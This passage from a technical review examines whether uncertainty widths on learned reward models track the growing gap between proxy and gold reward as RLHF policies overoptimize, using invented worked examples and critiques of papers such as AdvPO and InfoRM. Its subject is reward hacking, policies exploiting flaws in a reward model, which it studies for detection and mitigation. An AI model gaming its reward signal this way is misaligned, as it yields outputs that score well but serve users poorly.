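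Results from best-of-n may not carry over to reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, and they advise against comparing methods by KL. The two methods look more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward, although PPO starts with a larger gap between the two rewards and then peaks at a higher gold reward. PPO can also produce text that the SFT policy would almost never generate.

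A third option is to test the width on responses from a different policy, such as a larger language model. These are unfamiliar to the reward model, but nobody has selected them for high proxy scores. If the width ranks errors well on them and badly on the trained policy's responses, the failure probably comes from selection rather than distance from the data.

Measurements on the starting policy cannot replace any of these. Liu and colleagues estimate the correlation between proxy and true reward from the reference policy's responses, before any drift, and use it to limit how wrong the proxy might be. *RewardUQ* leaves out reinforcement learning to separate the quality of the uncertainty estimates from other factors that affect policy training. Testing this way is a reasonable first filter, since an estimate that fails on fixed preference pairs will probably fail under drift too.

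### Twelve responses, four measures

The invented data below show how the common measures work and how much they can disagree. Twelve responses to one prompt come from three checkpoints. Widths and errors both rise from each checkpoint to the next, but within each checkpoint the response with the largest width has the smallest error.

| Checkpoint | Widths | Absolute errors | Mean width | Mean error |
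|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.16 | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.5 |
| Middle | 0.20, 0.22, 0.24, 0.26 | 1.6, 1.4, 1.2, 1.0 | 0.23 | 1.3 |
| Late | 0.30, 0.32, 0.34, 0.36 | 2.4, 2.2, 2.0, 1.8 | 0.33 | 2.1 |

Spearman correlation replaces each value by its rank and then compares the ranks. With N items, no ties, and d for the difference between an item's two ranks,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / ( N (N² − 1) )

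In each checkpoint, the differences between the width ranks and the error ranks are −3, −1, 1 and 3, and their squares add up to 20. Over all twelve responses the squares add up to 60, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 360/1716 = 0.79. ρ is −1 within each checkpoint and +1 across the three checkpoint means, which are in the same order for widths and errors.

Kendall correlation is the share of item pairs that two quantities put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Here, widths and errors agree on the 48 pairs that join different checkpoints and disagree on the 18 pairs within a checkpoint, so the correlation is (48 − 18)/66 = 0.45. This means that the larger width goes with the larger error in 73% of pairs. This interpretation makes the measure convenient for groups of four or eight responses.

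AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a suitable measure when widths are used to flag large errors. It is the probability that a random response with a large error has a larger width than a random response with a small one, and 0.5 is chance. It requires a threshold for "large", preferably chosen before looking at the widths. With a threshold of 2.1, two of the late responses have large errors. The response with the large error has the larger width in 16 of the 20 pairs of a large and a small error, so AUROC is 0.80. Among the late responses alone, AUROC is 0.

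According to *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019), comparing AUROC across different prediction models can mislead. This applies to reward models because a better one makes fewer errors, and those that remain may be harder to detect. Its widths can therefore have a lower AUROC even if the scores left after filtering by width are more accurate.

A risk-coverage curve shows how the mean error changes as an experimenter discards the responses with the largest widths. To compute it, the experimenter sorts the responses from smallest width to largest and, for every i, records the mean error of the first i. The share of responses kept is called "coverage", which is unrelated to the coverage of an interval. The loss is usually 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, but *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines the risk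 for a general loss, so the definition also applies to absolute reward error.

The area under the curve, AURC, is the average of these mean errors, and lower is better. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) also writes it as a weighted sum over individual predictions. With twelve responses, the one with the smallest width has a weight of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/12 ≈ 3.1, because it enters all twelve averages, and the one with the largest width has a weight of 1/12. The same error therefore counts 37 times as much at the smallest width as at the largest. This weighting suits a warning signal, since the errors at small widths are the ones it fails to flag.

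| Measure | Checkpoint means | All twelve pooled | Within checkpoints | Value for an uninformative width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman | +1 | +0.79 | −1 | 0 |
| Kendall | +1 | +0.45 | −1 | 0 |
| AUROC, errors above 2.1 | – | 0.80 | 0 (late only) | 0.5 |
| AURC | – | 0.90 | 1.45 (average) | 1.30 |

The pooled AURC of 0.90 is close to the 0.75 of a perfect ordering, while the average over single checkpoints is worse than discarding at random. Pooled and averaged AURC can also disagree on real data. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), a medical-imaging paper, computes AURC separately on each of five data splits. Each split has its own confidence scaling, so an AURC pooled over all five can differ appreciably from their average.

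### Which level answers which question

The correlation between mean width and mean error across checkpoints shows whether a rising average width could signal when to stop training. The correlation across responses pooled from all checkpoints is relevant to a fixed alarm threshold for the whole run. Neither shows whether the width can improve individual updates, which requires comparing responses to the same prompt at the same checkpoint.

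In GRPO, subtracting the same penalty from every response in a group lowers the group's mean by the same amount, so no advantage changes. A width penalty therefore works only through differences between widths within the group. *Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026) gives each response a reward interval and weights the comparison between responses i and j by λ/(hᵢ + hⱼ + λ), where h is half the interval's length and λ controls how much length matters. In its example, three responses have interval midpoints of 0.65, 0.53 and 0.43 and true rewards of 0.54, 0.56 and 0.40. The second response is the best, but the midpoints alone give it an advantage of −0.007. The first response has the longest interval, so its comparisons get less weight, and the second response's advantage rises to +0.0025.

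The correction works because the most overrated response has the longest interval. If the first and third responses swapped interval lengths, the same formula would give the middle response −0.014, which is twice as far in the wrong direction as the result without intervals. If widths correlated with errors at 0.79 pooled across checkpoints but at −1 within each checkpoint, the correction would fail in this way throughout training.

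All three levels belong in any report of results. The within-prompt figure is usually an average of many correlations, one for each prompt and checkpoint. Each correlation is very noisy when computed from only four or eight responses, so estimating the average precisely takes many prompts.

### Controls and resampling

Any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated. In the invented data, the training step has a Spearman correlation of +1 with the mean error, the same as the width, and it needs no extra computation. At the checkpoint level, the width is therefore useful only if it predicts the mean error better than the step count and the KL divergence do.

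For single responses, a partial rank correlation can apply such controls. The experimenter ranks the widths and the errors, regresses both sets of ranks on the control variables and correlates the residuals. In the invented data, controlling for the checkpoint changes the correlation from the pooled +0.79 to −1. The log-ratio that the KL divergence averages is defined for each response, so it can also serve as a control.

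The analysis should control for response length separately, because longer responses could have both larger widths and larger errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies algorithms that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model, and reports that smaller models trained this way extrapolate more strongly on simple features such as length. A length correction in the training objective did not fix the overoptimization and may have made it worse, so length is probably not the whole cause. If the correlation between width and error disappeared after controlling for length, width might still flag bad responses, but no better than a word count would.

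Responses to the same prompt share a topic, a difficulty and a reference response, so they are not independent. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by recomputing a statistic on resampled data, should therefore draw whole prompts and keep all of a prompt's responses from every checkpoint together. For example, if 200 prompts have 16 responses each and errors on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the 3,200 responses estimate the mean error only about as precisely as 580 independent ones would.

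An experimenter can compare two uncertainty estimates by computing both on the same resamples and looking at the distribution of the difference. *Why Semantic Entropy Fails* (2026) uses this kind of paired bootstrap in comparing four uncertainty scores as predictors of gradient variance during policy training. All four scores correlated with gradient variance at p far below 0.05, but the strength of the correlations was quite different, so statistical significance is a low bar for widths too.

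Resampling prompts does not capture the variation between training runs. Neighbouring checkpoints of one run are nearly identical, so a hundred of them on a smooth upward curve provide far fewer than a hundred independent observations. Only repeated runs with different random seeds can show whether the relation between widths and errors is stable.

### Coverage after the policy has moved

Rank measures ignore the size of the widths. To test the size, the experimenter puts the proxy and gold rewards on the common scale, turns each width into an interval, proxy ± b × width, and counts how often the gold reward falls inside. The experimenter sets b to the 90th percentile of |error|/width on held-out SFT responses, so that the intervals cover the gold reward for 90% of those responses, then keeps b fixed and recomputes the coverage at each checkpoint.

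Suppose the errors on SFT responses are normal with mean zero and a standard deviation proportional to the width. For 90% coverage, b is then 1.645 times that proportion. Later in training, the widths grow by half while the standard deviation of the errors triples. The intervals then reach only 0.82 standard deviations to each side, and coverage falls from 90% to 59%. The correlation between widths and errors across checkpoints would still be high, because both rose.

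It also helps to compute the radius that would restore 90% coverage at each checkpoint. In this case, that radius is twice the original b. If the widths changed in proportion to the errors, the required radius would stay constant over the run, so a plot of it would show when that proportion changed.

High coverage does not show that widths track errors. In the twelve-response data, b = 8 covers every response at every checkpoint, even though the widths rank the errors backwards within each checkpoint. Very long intervals would cover everything too, so coverage should be reported with the average interval length. Average coverage can also hide poor coverage of a subgroup. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* distinguishes marginal coverage, which holds on average over responses, from conditional coverage, which holds for each kind of response. If 80% of responses are short and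 the intervals cover all of them, marginal coverage can be 90% even if the intervals cover only half of the long ones.

Setting b from a held-out set in this way is a form of conformal prediction, which uses past errors to build intervals with guaranteed coverage. The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that swapping calibration responses with new ones would not change their joint distribution. Lee and colleagues point out that policy updates can break exchangeability.

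*C-GRPO* (2026), which combines conformal prediction with GRPO, proves that coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the calibration and test distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. The paper calibrated a 7-billion-parameter model on school maths problems for 88% coverage, and coverage stayed well above the theoretical minimum even on graduate-level science questions. But this experiment tested a change in the questions, not the shift that a policy causes by searching for high scores.

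For best-of-n sampling, if the proxy scores have no ties, the total variation distance is n^(−1/(n−1)) × (1 − 1/n), which is 0.47 for n = 4 and 0.78 for n = 16. A 90% coverage guarantee on SFT responses therefore drops to 43% at n = 4 and 12% at n = 16, even though best-of-16 is still very mild optimization. Actual coverage may be much higher than these guarantees, so it has to be measured.

Lee and colleagues try to restore the guarantee during training. At every iteration they fit a classifier that separates the current policy's responses from the calibration responses, use it to estimate how much more common each kind of response has become, and reweight the calibration errors accordingly. If a kind of response has become far more common, its interval can widen to the whole range of possible rewards, which at least avoids overstating certainty. The method assumes that responses with the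 same summary features have about the same distribution of true reward before and after drift. Optimization against a flawed score is likely to violate this assumption, because it may favour the worse responses among those that look alike to the scorer.

### A penalty needs the right units

If the width only raises an alarm, it may only need to rank errors well. If it sets a penalty, its size also matters, because we subtract the penalty from the reward. Hahami and colleagues show that a Gaussian reward with mean μ and variance σ² should count as μ − σ²/(2β), so the penalty should be σ²/(2β).

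They derive it by imagining an adversary who replaces the believed reward distribution p with another distribution Q and pays a price of β × KL(Q‖p) for the change. The effective reward is the lowest value that the adversary can reach of the average reward under Q plus this price. The adversary's best choice is proportional to p(r) e^(−r/β), which shifts probability towards low rewards, and the resulting value is

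−β log E[ e^(−r/β) ]

where the average is over p. For a Gaussian, E[e^(−r/β)] equals exp( −μ/β + σ²/(2β²) ), and taking the logarithm gives μ − σ²/(2β).

Doubling every width leaves rank correlations, AUROC and risk-coverage curves unchanged, but it quadruples the penalty σ²/(2β) that is subtracted from the mean reward μ. Suppose β = 0.05, the KL coefficient Zhang and colleagues used in their runs on human preferences. Response P has μ = 4 and σ = 0.3, and response Q has μ = 3 and σ = 0.1. Their effective rewards are 3.1 and 2.9, so P wins. If both values of σ are doubled, the effective rewards become 0.4 and 2.6, so Q wins, even though the ranking of the responses by σ is the same.

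The coefficient depends on a simplifying choice. One β scales the adversary's penalty and another scales the penalty on policy drift, and Hahami and colleagues set them equal for simplicity, though they allow for a multiple of β in general. Without any KL penalty, the tied formula breaks down because a Gaussian has no worst case. They suspect that the freely tuned multipliers of earlier methods may have been compensating for miscalibration, which the fixed coefficient cannot do. A small reward ensemble is also not a reliable standard for setting the scale of σ, since by their calculation the variance estimate from five members has a relative error of about 71%.

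Predictions can rank well and still have the wrong scale. *CERO* (2026), a method for deciding how many responses to sample for each prompt during reinforcement learning, predicts how much the rewards within a group will vary. When the predictions were grouped into bins, the Spearman correlation between predicted and observed bin averages was 0.964, but the predictions were too high overall. They are good enough for choosing prompts but would be a poor basis for a penalty. Averaging within bins also smooths away the scatter of single groups. Across stretches of training, the Pearson correlation, which measures how close two quantities are to a straight-line relation, was only 0.769.

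### Errors that deserve more weight

All the measures so far count an error of 1 as equally bad wherever it occurs. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that in policy-gradient training, the effect of an error depends on where it occurs. The analysis uses a simplified policy with one prompt, a finite list of outputs and exact gradients. In that setting, an output's own contribution to its logit, the number that determines its probability, is proportional to its current probability times its advantage.

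An output whose proxy reward is below the policy's starting average generally gains no probability. If the proxy gives it −1 where the gold reward is −3, the error hardly affects training, unless the output is in fact the best one available. Errors on outputs that are very improbable at the start also have little effect, but the guarantee for them weakens quickly with training. The allowed starting probability shrinks as exp(−10B²T), where B is the length of the longest feature vector and T is the training time. With B = 1, each extra unit of T cuts it by a factor of about 22,000, so a response that was negligible under the SFT policy can matter a great deal later.

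Some proxy reward errors help training. In one of their simulations, the best output had a gold reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8 and all the others had −1. When the mediocre output started out much more likely than the best one, training on the gold rewards made the mediocre output even more likely, and progress stalled. When a proxy wrongly gave the mediocre output −1, the policy moved directly to the best output. A measure that counts every underestimate as a failure would give this proxy a worse score.

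In a practical test, Shang and colleagues trained four language models against each of 13 reward models and checked which accuracy measure best predicted the gain in gold reward. Their adjusted accuracy does not count a wrong ranking as an error when the worse responses all score below the policy's average. It usually predicted the gain better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Weighting examples by their probability under the policy did not help consistently.

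For widths, the analysis suggests computing each measure twice, once on all the sampled responses and once on those that the proxy scores above the policy's current average for the prompt. The second set contains the errors that training is about to reinforce. It has a narrower range of scores, and usually of errors, so the correlation between width and error should be somewhat lower there. If the correlation disappears, the width mostly flags responses that the policy was going to abandon anyway.

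## Experiments with a simulated gold reward

The main experimental test of the width comes from the researchers who proposed it. In a 2024 preprint, Zhang and colleagues plotted the width rising together with the gap between proxy and gold reward during PPO, but gave no correlation coefficient. *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues), presented at NeurIPS later that year, added Pearson correlations of 0.984 and 0.994. These almost certainly describe averages over many responses, and each comes from a single training run.

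### Training the gold and proxy models

The experiment uses two datasets. Anthropic HH has 170,000 dialogues, each with two assistant responses and a human label for the better one. TL;DR has Reddit posts with pairs of summaries. Zhang and colleagues randomly split each dataset in half, using one half for reward models and the other for policy training.

They fitted a gold reward model to the human labels on the first half of the data, starting from LLaMA-13B for TL;DR and from Vicuna-13B, a chat-tuned LLaMA, for HH. They then relabelled the same pairs with the gold model, drawing each label at random with its Bradley-Terry probability, and deliberately mislabelled 30% of the pairs. Human annotators typically agree with one another on 60 to 75% of comparisons, so a lot of noise is realistic. A LLaMA-7B proxy trained on these labels reached a validation accuracy of 0.69 on HH and 0.76 on TL;DR.

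The TL;DR accuracy of 0.76 is odd, because if 30% of validation labels were flipped at random, even a perfect predictor could match at most 70% of them. It must therefore come from labels without the added noise, unless the noise was milder than the description suggests. The HH accuracy of 0.69 is harder to interpret, since it would be nearly perfect on noisy labels but mediocre on clean ones.

The label noise also shrinks the proxy's scale. When 30% of labels are flipped, a preference probability p becomes 0.3 + 0.4p, which never exceeds 0.7. A proxy that fits these labels well learns a score difference of about 0.37 where the gold difference is 1, and about 0.76 where it is 3. On responses like those in the training data, the fitted difference cannot go much above 0.85, however large the gold difference is. Part of any raw gap between the two rewards is therefore a difference in scale.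 Gao and colleagues corrected for scale before comparing the rewards, but Zhang and colleagues describe no such step.

For fixed embeddings, the width is the same whether 0% or 30% of the labels are wrong, because the matrix M contains embeddings but no labels. Label noise can affect the claimed error bound only through the confidence radius b, which Zhang and colleagues tuned by hand.

They then ran PPO for 1,500 steps with a batch size of 64, responses of at most 512 tokens and no KL penalty, to provoke the most severe overoptimization. The KL axis in their plots runs to 200, while best-of-1,000 sampling reaches only about 5.9 nats. These runs therefore test the width under drift that is probably stronger than most developers would allow.

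The 7B proxy and the 13B gold model come from one family and learned from the same pairs of responses. This probably hides some of the proxy's errors. If both models learned from those pairs that longer answers are better, they would both overrate a very long answer, and the gap between them would stay small. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model with proxies of at most 4 billion. A larger gold model can still share mistakes with its proxy, but shared mistakes are especially likely between two models this similar.

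### How closely the width followed the gap

Zhang and colleagues logged the policy's responses every 10 steps, or 150 times per run, and computed the gold reward, proxy reward and width for each batch. They also measured how much the models within each of two reward ensembles disagreed on the same responses. One ensemble had three 7B models, which together need about three times the memory of the single proxy. The other had three 3B models built on OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of LLaMA, and was closer to the proxy in total size.

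| Uncertainty estimate | Pearson correlation with the gap, HH | Pearson correlation with the gap, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Elliptical width, one 7B model | 0.984 | 0.994 |
| Ensemble of three 7B models | 0.980 | 0.909 |
| Ensemble of three 3B models | 0.787 | −0.594 |

The width rose with the gap on both datasets. On TL;DR, the uncertainty of the three 3B models did not rise steadily, and over the whole run it tended to be lower when the gap was larger. Adding two more 3B models did not fix this. Zhang and colleagues suggest that small reward models capture the preferences too poorly, and that the size of the models matters more than their number.

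The negative correlation shows that not every quantity computed on a drifting policy's responses rises with the gap, so an uncertainty estimate can fail this test. But the test was harder for the 3B models than for the width, which comes from the 7B proxy, the model whose errors it has to flag. PPO had searched for responses that the proxy overrates, and the 3B models were not involved in that search. They may agree with one another on such a response, and even score it correctly, in which case their disagreement should be low and can't flag the proxy's error.

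Zhang and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a 3B policy and a 3B proxy against the same gold models. The width again rose with the gap on both datasets, although they give no coefficients for these runs. That makes four combinations of dataset and proxy size, all with LLaMA-type models, the same kind of label noise and the same policy-training algorithm. They don't explain what variation the shaded bands around the reward curves show, or mention repeating runs with different random seeds. With one run per combination, the difference between 0.984 and 0.980 on HH has no meaning, though the larger difference between 0.994 and 0.909 on TL;DR might.

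### Averages rather than single responses

The interpretation of 0.994 depends heavily on whether the plotted points are averages or single responses, which Zhang and colleagues never state. Several clues suggest they are averages. The plots against training steps are lines with one value per logged step. The caption of a companion plot for the same kind of run describes the "average uncertainty" of the generated responses. The plots for the Gaussian process variant have bars around each point, which makes sense only if a point summarizes several responses.

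The size of the correlation, 0.994, is the strongest clue that it was computed over batch averages rather than single responses. Even if errors were normal draws with standard deviations exactly proportional to the widths, the correlation between width and absolute error over single responses would stay below √(2/π), or about 0.80, however much the widths varied. Batch averages can easily reach 0.994 because the scatter cancels.

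Two averages that both rise throughout training can be highly correlated even if they have nothing else in common. For example, over a run that starts at step zero, a quantity proportional to the training step has a Pearson correlation of 0.98 with one proportional to the square root of the step, and 0.97 with one proportional to its square. The step count or the KL divergence might well have matched the width's correlation of 0.984 on HH, but Zhang and colleagues report no correlation for either.

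Each logged response has its own width, proxy reward and gold reward, so the same data could have been used to test much more directly whether responses with larger widths within a batch have larger errors. A per-response penalty relies on this relationship. The published correlations can't establish it, because they could arise whether the width ranks responses by error perfectly at each step or ranks them at random while its average drifts upward.

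The average gap also lets overestimates and underestimates cancel, which matters most early in training, before PPO has pushed the errors in one direction.

### The Gaussian process variant

Zhang and colleagues tried one alternative estimate computed from the same embeddings. A Gaussian process predicts an unknown function from examples by assuming that similar inputs have similar outputs, and it comes with a variance for each prediction. They measured similarity with the radial basis function kernel,

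k(e, e′) = exp( −‖e − e′‖² / (2l²) )

in which l sets the distance over which similarity fades. The variance at a new embedding e is

σ²(e) = k(e, e) − k(e, Φ) [K + σₙ²I]⁻¹ k(Φ, e)

where Φ stands for the stored training embeddings, K for their similarities to one another and σₙ² for the noise in the outputs. The first term equals 1, and the second subtracts whatever the stored examples reveal about e.

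With a single stored example, l = 1 and σₙ² = 0.1, the variance is 0.09 at the example itself, 0.67 at a distance of 1 and 0.98 at a distance of 2. It barely changes beyond that because its maximum is 1. The elliptical width has no maximum, and doubling an embedding doubles its width.

If the kernel is the plain inner product eᵀe′, the formula above reduces to σₙ² times the squared elliptical width, with λ = σₙ² and M built from the stored embeddings. The two methods therefore differ in their kernel and in how many examples they use. Zhang and colleagues used 2,000 randomly sampled training points for the Gaussian process. Half of HH, less the validation pairs, would contain about 153,000 responses, so the Gaussian process used about 1% of the embeddings that went into M.

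On HH the Gaussian process behaved much like the width. On TL;DR its uncertainty rose considerably between steps 100 and 500, while the width stayed low. The mean proxy and gold rewards still agreed at that stage, so Zhang and colleagues count the rise against the Gaussian process and prefer the width.

The early rise could be a false alarm. Since the variance saturates, a kernel of this type responds strongly to the first steps away from the stored points, and with only 2,000 points stored, more responses will look unfamiliar. But the two rewards agree on average, and single responses might already have had large errors that cancelled. The policy may also have left the data by step 500, with the errors coming later. In that case the rise would be an early warning, which is more useful than one that comes as the gap opens, when the gold reward may already be falling. The published plots don't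 show which of these happened.

Zhang and colleagues compared two candidate estimates on two datasets, adopted the one that followed the gap better, and reported its correlation on the same datasets. The width was chosen partly because of its 0.994 correlation on TL;DR, so that figure slightly overstates how well the width would do on a third dataset. This selection is mild, because there were only two candidates and the width did well on HH regardless.

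### What the penalized policies add

The other half of the evidence concerns policies trained with a penalty. AdvPO, the method that Zhang and colleagues build on the width, is easy to mistake for a per-response width penalty. It looks for the reward head within the confidence region that makes the current policy look worst relative to the reference responses, and then trains the policy against that head. With g for the average embedding of the policy's responses minus that of the references, the worst head has a closed form:

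φ_worst = φ̂ − b M⁻¹g / √( gᵀM⁻¹g )

With the earlier matrix M (diagonal entries 100 and 4), a radius of b = 2, and an average drift of g = (1, 0.5), the formula lowers the first weight of the head by 0.07 and the second by 0.93. The reward therefore falls by 0.93 for a response with embedding (0, 1) and rises by 0.93 for one with embedding (0, −1). Both responses have a width of 0.5, so a per-response penalty of b times the width would subtract 1 from each. AdvPO instead penalizes the direction in which the average response has moved and rewards responses that lie the other way.

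AdvPO can therefore work well even if widths predict the errors of single responses poorly. Its penalty is also gentler than the per-response one, because the width of an average is never larger than the average of the widths. A policy whose responses spread out evenly around the references gets no penalty under AdvPO but a large one under the per-response scheme.

In the runs with a gold reward, plain PPO raised the proxy reward, but the gold reward eventually fell. AdvPO kept the gold reward high and the KL divergence from the SFT policy small. The PPO baseline had no KL penalty, which makes it easy to beat. An ordinary KL penalty or early stopping would also keep the policy close to the SFT policy, so the informative comparison is with a PPO run stopped at its best point or held to the same KL.

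Zhang and colleagues also note that the average width stays stable under AdvPO and climbs under PPO. This is nearly true by construction, because they chose b² partly to keep the width stable late in training. But the tuning does not affect the correlations from the plain PPO runs, because multiplying every width by the same b leaves a Pearson correlation unchanged.

For a test closer to practice, they trained 7B reward models on the real human labels, set the KL coefficient to 0.05 and compared the resulting policies on 200 HH prompts and 100 TL;DR prompts. This experiment uses no gold reward. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, with the order swapped, and three people voted when its verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie. The p-values in the table come from a sign test on the wins and losses, which ignores ties and was not part of the original analysis.

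| Comparison | HH: wins and losses | HH: p | TL;DR: wins and losses | TL;DR: p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-response width penalty against plain PPO | 33.5% and 27.0% | 0.28 | 50% and 30% | 0.03 |
| AdvPO against plain PPO | 31.0% and 20.0% | 0.04 | 75% and 18% | below 0.001 |
| AdvPO against PPO with reference responses | 35.5% and 25.0% | 0.07 | 55% and 39% | 0.12 |
| AdvPO against AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5% and 30.5% | 0.34 | 74% and 17% | below 0.001 |

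The first row is the most direct test of the width as a penalty. On HH it amounts to 67 wins and 54 losses, which chance could easily produce. The TL;DR result is stronger, but another version of the preprint by Zhang and colleagues has 70.3% wins and 26.7% losses for the same comparison, a margin of 44 points instead of 20, with ties at 3% instead of 20%. The HH figures are identical in both versions. The TL;DR difference, whatever caused it, is a reason not to rely on the exact size of the margin.

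Much of AdvPO's large win over PPO on TL;DR comes from the reference responses. In the preprint version with the 70.3% figure, Zhang and colleagues found that AdvPO without references beat plain PPO by only 45% to 39%. When they gave PPO the reference responses too, the full AdvPO's lead shrank from 57 points to 16. The third row of the table best isolates the contribution of the width. The results there favour the width on both datasets, but by margins that would not be surprising if it had no real effect.

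The way the final models were picked also favours AdvPO. The PPO model was the checkpoint with the highest reward on validation prompts, while the AdvPO model was a checkpoint with a high reward and no continuous increase in the width. In this experiment the validation reward comes from the learned reward model, so under overoptimization the rule for PPO tends to favour an overoptimized checkpoint. The rule for AdvPO amounts to early stopping guided by the width. Some of AdvPO's advantage may therefore come from when training stopped rather than from the penalty. That would still support using the width as a stopping signal, but KL divergence or a fixed number of steps might have worked as well.

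A penalty can also help for reasons unrelated to reward model error. Zhang and colleagues noticed that subtracting anything from the reward acts like a lower learning rate. To avoid this, they rescaled the penalized reward in AdvPO to the size of the original. They describe this rescaling only for AdvPO's own objective, so it is unclear whether they also applied it to the per-response penalty in the first row. If they did not, the lower effective learning rate would explain some of that row's result, because a policy that learns more slowly drifts less in 1,500 steps and therefore overoptimizes less. A penalty drawn from random numbers could have some of the same effect.

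So the win rates are compatible both with a width that tracks errors well and with one that does little more than slow the policy down. An experimenter could easily distinguish these cases by shuffling the widths among the responses in each batch before subtracting them, which keeps their distribution but removes any connection to the errors. If the policy trained with shuffled widths were just as good, the ranking of responses by width would have contributed nothing.

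### Error growth under drift in later work

The AdvPO experiments show that error grows with drift but not why, and the cause determines whether the width could track the error. One cause is distribution shift, since the parameters that fit SFT responses best do not stay the best once the policy moves. Ackermann and colleagues analysed this shift in 2025, measuring a reward model's error by its preference loss on pairs of responses drawn from the current policy.

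Their definition of error differs from the gap that Zhang and colleagues plotted. If a proxy overrates every response of the drifted policy by exactly 2 points, the plotted gap is 2, but the preference loss does not change because both responses in each pair gain the same 2 points. The reverse also happens, when a proxy is right on average but ranks the current responses badly. Policy updates depend on how responses to the same prompt compare, so the preference loss is closer to what steers training. It is also harder for the width to predict, since it depends on differences between responses that have drifted together.

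To bound the harm from ignoring drift, Ackermann and colleagues add two terms. The first is how much worse the ordinary reward model does on the current policy's pairs than on SFT pairs. The second is how much worse the model fitted to the current policy does on SFT pairs than on the current policy's pairs. They claim that both terms are positive whenever the policies differ, but the first can be negative if the drifted policy's pairs are easier to rank. Suppose the ordinary model has a loss of 0.60 on SFT pairs and 0.55 on current pairs, while the model fitted to current pairs has 0.65 and 0.50. The first term is −0.05 and the second is 0.15. Their sum is positive, and with enough data it can never be negative, so the conclusion that drift can do lasting damage still holds.

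Their remedy, off-policy corrected reward modelling, refits the reward model on the old labels with new weights. Each preference pair gets the weight

w = [ πⁱ(chosen) πⁱ(rejected) ] / [ π¹(chosen) π¹(rejected) ]

where πⁱ is the probability under the current policy and π¹ the probability under the SFT policy. If the current policy is three times as likely as the SFT policy to produce each of the two responses, the pair counts nine times. No new labels are necessary. Refitting after every policy update would cost too much, so they refit only after a fixed number of updates. They illustrate the idea on a task where each action is a point in a plane. A reward model fitted to the starting policy's samples is accurate there and wrong where the policy goes next, and standard PPO stalls. After 200,000 samples, refitting with weights makes the model accurate around the new policy, and training can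 continue.

The difficulty is that the weights become extreme as the policy drifts. Ackermann and colleagues prove that the excess loss of the refitted model is at most

4W × (complexity of the model class) + W C √( (2/N) ln(2/δ) )

with probability 1 − δ, where W is the largest possible weight, C the largest possible loss and N the number of comparisons. Best-of-n sampling shows how quickly W grows. It makes the favoured response up to n times as likely, so a pair can have a weight of up to n². With 100,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05, the second term alone is 0.14 C at n = 4 and exceeds C at n = 11. Since the loss is never above C in the first place, the guarantee has run out by then, at a drift of about 1.5 nats. Practical versions can limit the weights, for example by raising them to a power between 0 and 1, which reduces the variance but leaves some of the bias that the weights were meant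 to remove.

Reweighting also changes how the width should be computed, because weights are not extra data and can't simply be put into the data matrix. Suppose that ten comparisons test the same direction and each has a weight of 9. Using the weighted matrix would treat them as 90 comparisons and give a squared width of 1/90, ignoring λ. The head's actual variance in that direction is still proportional to 1/10, because there are only ten labels. Using the squared weights for the label noise gives the correct value, 9² × 10 / 90² = 1/10.

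Ackermann and colleagues' analysis helps explain how a high correlation like the one in the AdvPO plots could arise from the wrong cause. Suppose the embedding is a single number t, such as a response's extra length compared with the SFT average. The gold reward is t − ct², so some extra length is good and a lot is bad. The SFT responses lie close to t = 0 on both sides, so a linear proxy learns a slope of about 1 and misses the ct² term. For a drifted response, the proxy's error is ct² and the width is proportional to t. If t increases steadily during training, the width and the error have a Pearson correlation of 0.97.

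In this example the width doesn't measure the cause of the error, which is that the proxy cannot represent the curve at any sample size. Four times as many comparisons would halve every width but leave the error and the correlation of 0.97 unchanged. A radius b that was just large enough to cover the errors would then have to double.

The AdvPO experiments cannot rule this out because they used one preference set for each dataset. A direct check would be to train proxies on, say, 10,000 and 100,000 comparisons labeled by the same gold model, then score one fixed collection of drifted responses with both. If the head's uncertainty causes most of the error, the error should fall with the width, by a factor of about three. If the widths shrink but the error hardly changes, the proxy has an error that more data of the same kind won't fix, and the width's rise during policy training only accompanies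 that error.

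## Studies that label hacked responses with a judge

Training runs on real human preferences have no gold reward, so testing a warning signal on them requires other evidence that a score is wrong. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues had GPT-4 label the policy's responses as "hacked" if they appeared to exploit a flaw in the reward model. They compared these labels with a close relative of the elliptical width, which separated hacked responses from normal ones in a reward model of their own design. But they found that unusual embeddings did not reliably mark hacked responses in an ordinary reward model, the kind for which Zhang and colleagues proposed the width.

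### A reward model with a bottleneck

Their reward model, InfoRM, squeezes each response through a narrow layer before scoring it. A linear layer turns the language model's last hidden state into a mean μ and a scale s for each of 128 or 256 coordinates. The model then draws a latent vector, h = μ + s × (random normal noise), and a small network turns h into the score. Training maximizes

log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ) − β [ KL(chosen) + KL(rejected) ]

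where KL measures how far a response's latent distribution is from a standard normal one, and β here is the price of that divergence. For one coordinate the KL term is ½(μ² + s² − 1 − log s²). A coordinate with μ = 0 and s = 1 costs nothing, and it also carries no information about the response. A coordinate with μ = 2 and s = 0.5 costs 2.3 nats, or 0.23 after multiplying by the recommended β of 0.1. Predicting a preference at 50% costs 0.69 on the same scale, so the model can only afford to encode features that clearly improve its predictions. This is an information bottleneck, and its purpose is to discard features such as length that happen to accompany good answers.

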